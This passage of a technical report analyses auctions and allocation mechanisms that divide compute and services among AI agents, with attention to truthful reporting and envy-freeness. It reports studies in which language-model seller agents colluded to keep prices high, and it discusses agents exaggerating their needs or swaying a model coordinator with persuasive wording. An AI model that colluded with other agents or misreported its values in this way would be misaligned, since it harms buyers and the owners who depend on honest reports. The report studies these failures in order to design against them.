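Market experiments suggest that using different models does not reliably prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between agents generally weakened this collusion, but a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

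*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers running on a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not always less prone to collude than groups running on only one of the models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion, and cites an experiment in which enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. The agents in these experiments were sellers setting prices, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that bid for compute.

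### Identical models, identical choices

Copies of one model can act alike without agreeing to, because they respond similarly to similar inputs. This doesn't change an agent's best report under a truthful mechanism, but it affects who gains. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) points out that if exact clones bid in a second-price auction, the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays its full value. If every clone values a slot at 10, the winner pays 10 and gains nothing.

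Shared mistakes are more harmful. If all the clones overestimate the slot's value and bid 12, the winner pays 12 for something worth 10 and envies the losers. Overbidding costs an agent money only if a rival also bids above the slot's true value, which is likely when the rivals are clones with the same flaw.

Azevedo and Budish's guarantee for large groups assumes that agents report independently, so similar reports also undermine it. In their auction example, the exception to the guarantee arises when every agent makes the same request, which is unlikely among varied agents but quite possible among copies with the same prompt.

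*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested similar behaviour in recent models, without a coordinator to assign resources. Nine agents chose between a server that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. Each agent's goal was to complete its own job. It had one round left and had just learned that the larger server was working again, but it could not see the other agents' choices. The researchers ran 24 such groups with each model.

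GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to the larger server. This left the smaller server almost idle, so each group completed only about six of the eight possible jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Nine agents choosing independently with the best possible probabilities would average 7.4 jobs.

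Giving each agent a different number, with no explanation of its purpose, raised the average for GPT-6.1 Sol from 6.0 to 7.25 and for Gemini from 5.0 to 7.25. Giving every agent in a group the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.1 and raised Gemini's only to 5.5. Different numbers had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, whose agents kept choosing the larger server.

Ezaki and colleagues used no prices or reported valuations, so they did not test truthfulness. Their agents failed to spread out because each had to choose a server alone. A coordinator that collects reports and has a rule for breaking ties can assign eight of the nine jobs even if all the reports are identical. If the jobs are equally valuable and can run equally well on either server, each of the eight winners makes a Clarke payment equal to its job's full value, so the ninth agent has no reason to envy them.

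## Do existing coordinators of AI agents achieve both properties?

In 2026, several research groups proposed systems that divide serving capacity, tasks or bandwidth among AI agents and their users. Some of these systems come with a proof that honest reporting is best. None of the seven discussed here has envy-freeness among its main results, so the statements below about envy are inferences from the theorems in earlier sections of this report.

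### An auction for places in the queue

When requests reach a language-model provider faster than its hardware can answer them, some users have to wait. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lets users bid for an earlier place. For each request, the user reports how much moving it from last place to first would be worth. A place in between is worth that amount multiplied by the share of other requests served later. In a queue of three, a request worth 8 in first place is worth 4 in second place and nothing in third.

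The coordinator considers only orders that keep together requests beginning with the same long text. Such requests run faster one after another because the server stores intermediate results for text it has processed. The auction uses the bids only to decide which group of requests goes first. Suppose group $c$ has $N_c$ requests whose bids add up to $F_c$, and group $d$ has $N_d$ requests whose bids add up to $F_d$. Serving $c$ first puts each of its requests ahead of $N_d$ others, which contributes an amount proportional to $F_c N_d$. Serving $d$ first contributes $F_d N_c$ on the same scale, so the group with the higher average bid should go first.

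Harris and colleagues prove that the auction is truthful and individually rational, pays no subsidies, and maximises total value over the permitted orders. The auction uses Clarke payments with one adjustment. To calculate the loss a user causes, the coordinator sets that user's bids to zero but leaves its requests in the queue. If it removed the requests, the other users would have fewer requests behind them, and users who bid nothing would receive money.

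Keeping related requests together always preserves at least half the value of the best unrestricted order. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model and artificial values, the auction achieved about 80% of that value. Serving requests strictly by bid would achieve all of it, but in one workload this made the average wait for the first word of an answer twelve times as long.

If each user has one request and no two requests share text, each user wants one place in the queue. Leonard's theorem then implies that the payments prevent envy. With shared text, envy may be unavoidable. Suppose three users have one request each, and requests A and B begin with the same text while request C is unrelated.

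| Request | Value of first place | Place | Value received | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | First | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 8 | Second | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have an average bid of 4, so C goes first. C's user envies A's user, because second place for free would be worth 2.5 to it. No other payments would make the allocation envy-free, because it is not locally efficient. Swapping A and C would raise total value from 9 to 10.5, but the coordinator rules out this swap because it would put C between A and B. In the paper's own illustration, a request with an \$8 bid also comes after one with a \$3 bid.

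The truthfulness result covers one batch of requests at a time. For users with a budget to spread over many batches, Harris and colleagues provide a bidding program that scales down all of a user's bids when the user spends faster than planned. In simulations, this lowered total value by about 10%. A coordinator that checked for envy would then use the scaled-down bids instead of the users' real values.

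### A market for packaged services

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, agents buy "slices", packaged services with a fixed speed and quality in each round. A slice might turn a camera feed into a description of traffic and pass it to a language model. Agents report their tasks, with values and deadlines, and each task uses at most one slice. The coordinator maximises total reported value and charges Clarke payments, calculated by removing an agent and all its tasks. The paper proves that this mechanism is truthful and individually rational, and that it pays no subsidies.

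The paper also proves that market-clearing prices, which are envy-free, exist if slices share capacity in a sufficiently orderly way. The market therefore has truthful payments and envy-free payments, but the paper does not show that any single set of payments has both properties.

If every agent has one task and each type of slice has its own fixed stock, Leonard's theorem implies that the Clarke payments also prevent envy. The theorem does not directly cover stocks that depend on one another, for example when two types of slice run on the same machine.

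Envy is possible when an agent has several tasks. Suppose there are two identical slices, agent 1 has one task worth 10, and agent 2 has two tasks worth 8 each. Each agent gets one slice. Agent 1 pays 8, because agent 2 could have used that slice for its second task, and agent 2 pays nothing. Agent 1 has a utility of 2 but would have 10 with agent 2's slice and payment.

Giving the agents equal numbers of tasks would not be enough to prevent this, because Agent 1 could have a second task worth nothing and the outcome would be the same. The theorem about equal capacities treats an agent's tasks as interchangeable, which is often unrealistic. If types of slice differ so much that agents could value them in any pattern, and three or more agents have unequal numbers of tasks, Feldman and Lai's result rules out efficient, truthful and envy-free payments.

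The same values cause envy in the inference auction. Suppose user 1 has one request worth 10 and user 2 has two worth 8 each, with no shared text. User 1 pays 8 for first place and has a utility of 2. User 2 gets second place for free, which would be worth 5 to user 1, so user 1 envies user 2. It is unclear whether other payments could prevent this, because the impossibility proofs cover agents that may prefer different items, and here everybody prefers an earlier place.

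### When the allocation is only nearly optimal

VCG payments are truthful only if the coordinator finds an allocation with the highest total reported value. Coordinators often use faster methods that only approximate this maximum. A common one is the greedy rule, which accepts the most valuable task first, then the next most valuable that still fits, and so on.

Suppose there are two machines, each able to support one slice. Service b needs both machines, service a needs only the first, and service c needs only the second. Agent 1 values b at 10, agent 2 values a at 8, and agent 3 values c at 8. Serving agents 2 and 3 gives the best total, 16, but the greedy rule serves only agent 1, for a total of 10.

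If agent 2 reports 11, the greedy rule serves it first. Service b no longer fits, so agent 3 gets c. Without agent 2, the greedy rule would have produced a value of 10 for the others, and now they have 8, so agent 2 pays 2. It gains 6 by lying. An agent can also lose when everyone is honest. Agent 1 then pays 16 for a service worth 10, because the greedy rule would have produced a value of 16 without it.

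Under VCG payments, an agent's gain from lying can't exceed the amount by which the coordinator missed the optimum, because a lie helps only if it raises the sum of the agent's own true value and the others' reported value. In the example, the gain and the shortfall are both 6. This limit may still be large for a single agent. If 100 agents share a total value of 1,000, missing the optimum by 1% could let one agent gain 10, as much as the average agent's entire value.

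*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* measures these gains in simulations. It compares three layouts with the same eight service nodes and capacities. Each node limits the total number of slices from a group of types. In two of the layouts, any two groups are either nested or separate, and the greedy rule is exact. In the third, one extra link makes two groups partly overlap. One agent at a time tries at least seven reports while the others are honest, across twenty combinations of agent count (8 to 90) and capacity (10% to 100% of the full level).

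In the two orderly layouts, no lie gained an agent more than a rounding error. Agents that halved their reported values lost about 0.086 on average. In the overlapping layout, at least one lie was profitable in each of the thirteen combinations where the greedy rule missed the optimum, and no lie was profitable in the seven where it found the optimum.

With 90 agents and full capacity, the greedy rule missed the optimum in 15.7% of rounds. The best lie gained 0.151 on average over ten runs, and 0.364 at most. By comparison, each slice sold on this layout was worth about 0.64 in a related experiment. The greedy rule always achieved at least 95% of the best total in that experiment, so agents can gain by lying even when the total value is close to optimal.

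The paper's main experiments use a different procedure, in which prices rise and fall with demand. Under this procedure, agents could gain by lying even in one of the orderly layouts, most often by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. The price search stops after 15 steps, and the coordinator then rations slices by reported surplus, so an agent that reports higher values gets priority. In that layout, the share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of capacity. An operator therefore can't assume that a market is truthful just because a VCG version of it would be.

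Reserving capacity so that the groups no longer overlap makes the greedy rule exact again. This reduced sales in the overlapping layout by about 18 slices per round, from about 92. Finding the exact optimum instead can take too long when there are many agents and the capacity limits overlap.

### Routing, workflows and bandwidth

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matches clients' requests to AI agents that can each serve a limited number at a time. A client pays the loss it causes other clients plus the cost of serving it. The coordinator solves the matching problem exactly, which the paper stresses is necessary for truthfulness. The paper proves truthfulness only for the clients. It assumes that the serving agents' costs are accurate, because a trusted intermediary calculates them from the number of tokens used.

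Serving a client costs less if the agent still has the earlier part of the conversation in memory, so two clients may pay different amounts for the same agent. A client that compares bills may therefore envy another that is cheaper to serve. If every client has one request and takes into account what serving it in the other's place would cost, Leonard's theorem implies that no client envies another.

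*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) has no payments. It splits a question into steps and gives each step to the model with the highest score, which rises with the model's reported confidence and falls with its cost. Models are often overconfident, so the system first adjusts each report using the models' past accuracy. On a test of visual mathematics, accuracy was 2 percentage points above that of the better single model with this adjustment, and 4 points below it without. The adjustment corrects honest mistakes, but a model that benefited from winning would still have a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

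In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, agents buy an unfinished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. Winners pay their own bids, although this gives agents a reason to bid below their values. In the paper's second-price version, the buyer pays the second-highest bid but the seller receives the highest, so the platform covers the difference. In one test, a task was worth $0.88 to its only eligible buyer, who paid nothing, so the platform paid the seller the full $0.88. The market can work well without truthful bidding. On a news-research task, it succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent that used the same language model and planned every step itself.

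Two other systems adapt the second-price auction. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), model providers report their cost and their chance of answering a query acceptably. The winner's pay depends on the runner-up's score and on an evaluation of the answer. *Bring Your Own Objective* (Narang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) auctions bandwidth on every link of a data-centre network many times a second. Operators can use virtual credits instead of money.

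| System | What agents compete for | What they report | Payments | Truthful? | Envy if reports are honest (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference auction of Harris and colleagues | Places in a queue | Value of first place for each request | VCG | Yes, within a batch | None with one request per user and no shared text, otherwise possible |
| *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* | Packaged services | Tasks, values, deadlines | VCG | Yes, if the allocation is exact | None with one task per agent and separate stocks, possible with several tasks |
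| IEMAS, by Liu and colleagues | Time of serving agents | Clients' values | VCG plus serving cost | Yes, for clients | Possible when serving costs differ |
| Agora, by Zhou and colleagues | Steps of a problem | Confidence | None | No proof | No prediction |
| *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* | The next turn on a task | Bids | Winner's own bid | No | Not applicable, since agents learn to underbid |
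| Routing auction of Chen and colleagues | Queries to answer | Chance of success, cost | Based on runner-up and evaluation | Yes, for expected surplus | None by providers' own estimates |
| Bandwidth auction of Narang and colleagues | Network bandwidth | Bids for each time slot | Highest losing bid on each link | Rules discourage manipulation | No prediction |

### Language models as coordinators

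Some developers may simply ask a language model to divide the resources fairly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 in this role, using ten problems from an earlier experiment with people. In each problem, a few individuals have known values for three to six items, and some problems also include money to distribute. Each model received each problem 100 times, with an instruction to find the fairest allocation.

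Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose an envy-free allocation in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. The other three models did so less often than people. Claude usually gave each individual one item they valued highly and, if necessary, threw the rest away. Only GPT-4o used money to remove envy.

An example from the paper shows how much value that can lose. Agent 1 values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and agent 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving agent 1 the first item, giving agent 2 the second and discarding the third is envy-free, with a total value of 85. Giving agent 1 the third item as well raises the total to 120, but agent 2 then envies agent 1 by 20. If the agents can pay each other, any payment from agent 1 to agent 2 between 10 and 30 removes the envy, and no item has to be discarded.

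The models' choices also depended on how the researchers posed the problem. When GPT-4o and Claude chose from a list of allocations instead of constructing one, they consistently picked those that made the individuals' utilities as equal as possible. All the models answered differently when they were one of the recipients, whereas people's answers did not change significantly.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied models as recipients. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, who answered ten each. In every question, four individuals shared ten items without payments, and the model either said whether its own share was acceptable or chose whether to swap it for someone else's. The models included GPT-5.6-Terra, which is newer than any in the earlier study.

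The models were more likely than people to approve envy-free divisions and less likely to approve divisions that met only weaker standards. They almost never accepted a swap that would help another recipient at their own expense, though people sometimes did. Overall, the models' answers matched those of the corresponding people 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time, less often than a much smaller model, so more capable models do not seem to agree with people more closely.

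Even a model that always chose envy-free outcomes could reward lying. In the example with three items, suppose the coordinator always finds the efficient allocation and then sets the smallest payment that removes envy. With honest reports, agent 2 receives 10. If it reports a value of 44 for the first item instead of its true value of 35, agent 1 still gets that item, but agent 2's apparent envy rises from 20 to 29, and it receives 14.5. Both outcomes are envy-free according to the reports.

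Truthfulness depends on what the coordinator would have done if agents had reported different values. This is hard to work out for a language model, because it has no written rule and may answer the same reports differently from one run to the next. Agents can try to influence it with arguments and phrasing as well as false values.

A safer design uses the language model only to translate agents' descriptions into valuations and leaves the allocation and payments to a fixed program. If the program uses VCG payments and finds the exact optimum, an agent does best when the program receives its true valuation. An agent would then have reason to adjust its wording only if the model mistranslated an honest description.

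### Whose envy counts

An agent's envy depends on the valuation it acts on, but its owner pays the bill and may complain even if the agent envies no one. The low agreement between models and people in the study by Han and colleagues suggests that a coordinator can't treat an agent's approval as evidence that its owner would be satisfied.

When one owner has several agents, whether an allocation is envy-free can also depend on whether we compare agents or owners. Suppose a coordinator gives away three identical slots, one to owner A's only agent and one to each of owner B's two agents. No agent envies another, because each has one slot. But if owner A has enough work for two slots, it would rather have what owner B has. Conversely, an agent without a slot may envy a rival's agent while its owner is content, because another of the owner's agents has a better slot.

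If different people or companies own the agents, envy between owners usually matters more than envy between agents. The coordinator can test for it by treating everything an owner's agents receive as one bundle and adding up the agents' payments. The inference auction and the service market already calculate payments for each owner as a whole if each owner has one account, because they consider all of a user's requests or all of an agent's tasks together. IEMAS calculates a payment for each request separately, so an owner with several requests might gain by withholding one.

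If all the agents serve one owner, envy-freeness is unnecessary. The owner benefits from the total value, whichever agent produces it, and payments between the agents only move credits between internal accounts. The owner therefore has no reason to change the allocation when one agent envies another's slot, unless the change would increase total value. Requiring envy-freeness could also rule out the fastest schedule for a batch of tasks, because sometimes no payments can make that schedule envy-free.

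Truthfulness may still matter to a single owner. If developers have trained or instructed each agent to succeed at its own task, the agents may exaggerate their needs, and the owner's resources would then go to the wrong tasks. Different teams in one company may also behave like separate owners. Narang and colleagues observe that priorities are hard to assign in a shared data centre because every team believes its own traffic is critical.

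A single owner can also find waste by checking whether any payments could make an allocation envy-free. If none could, some exchange of bundles would increase total value, and the owner should make that exchange if it is technically possible.
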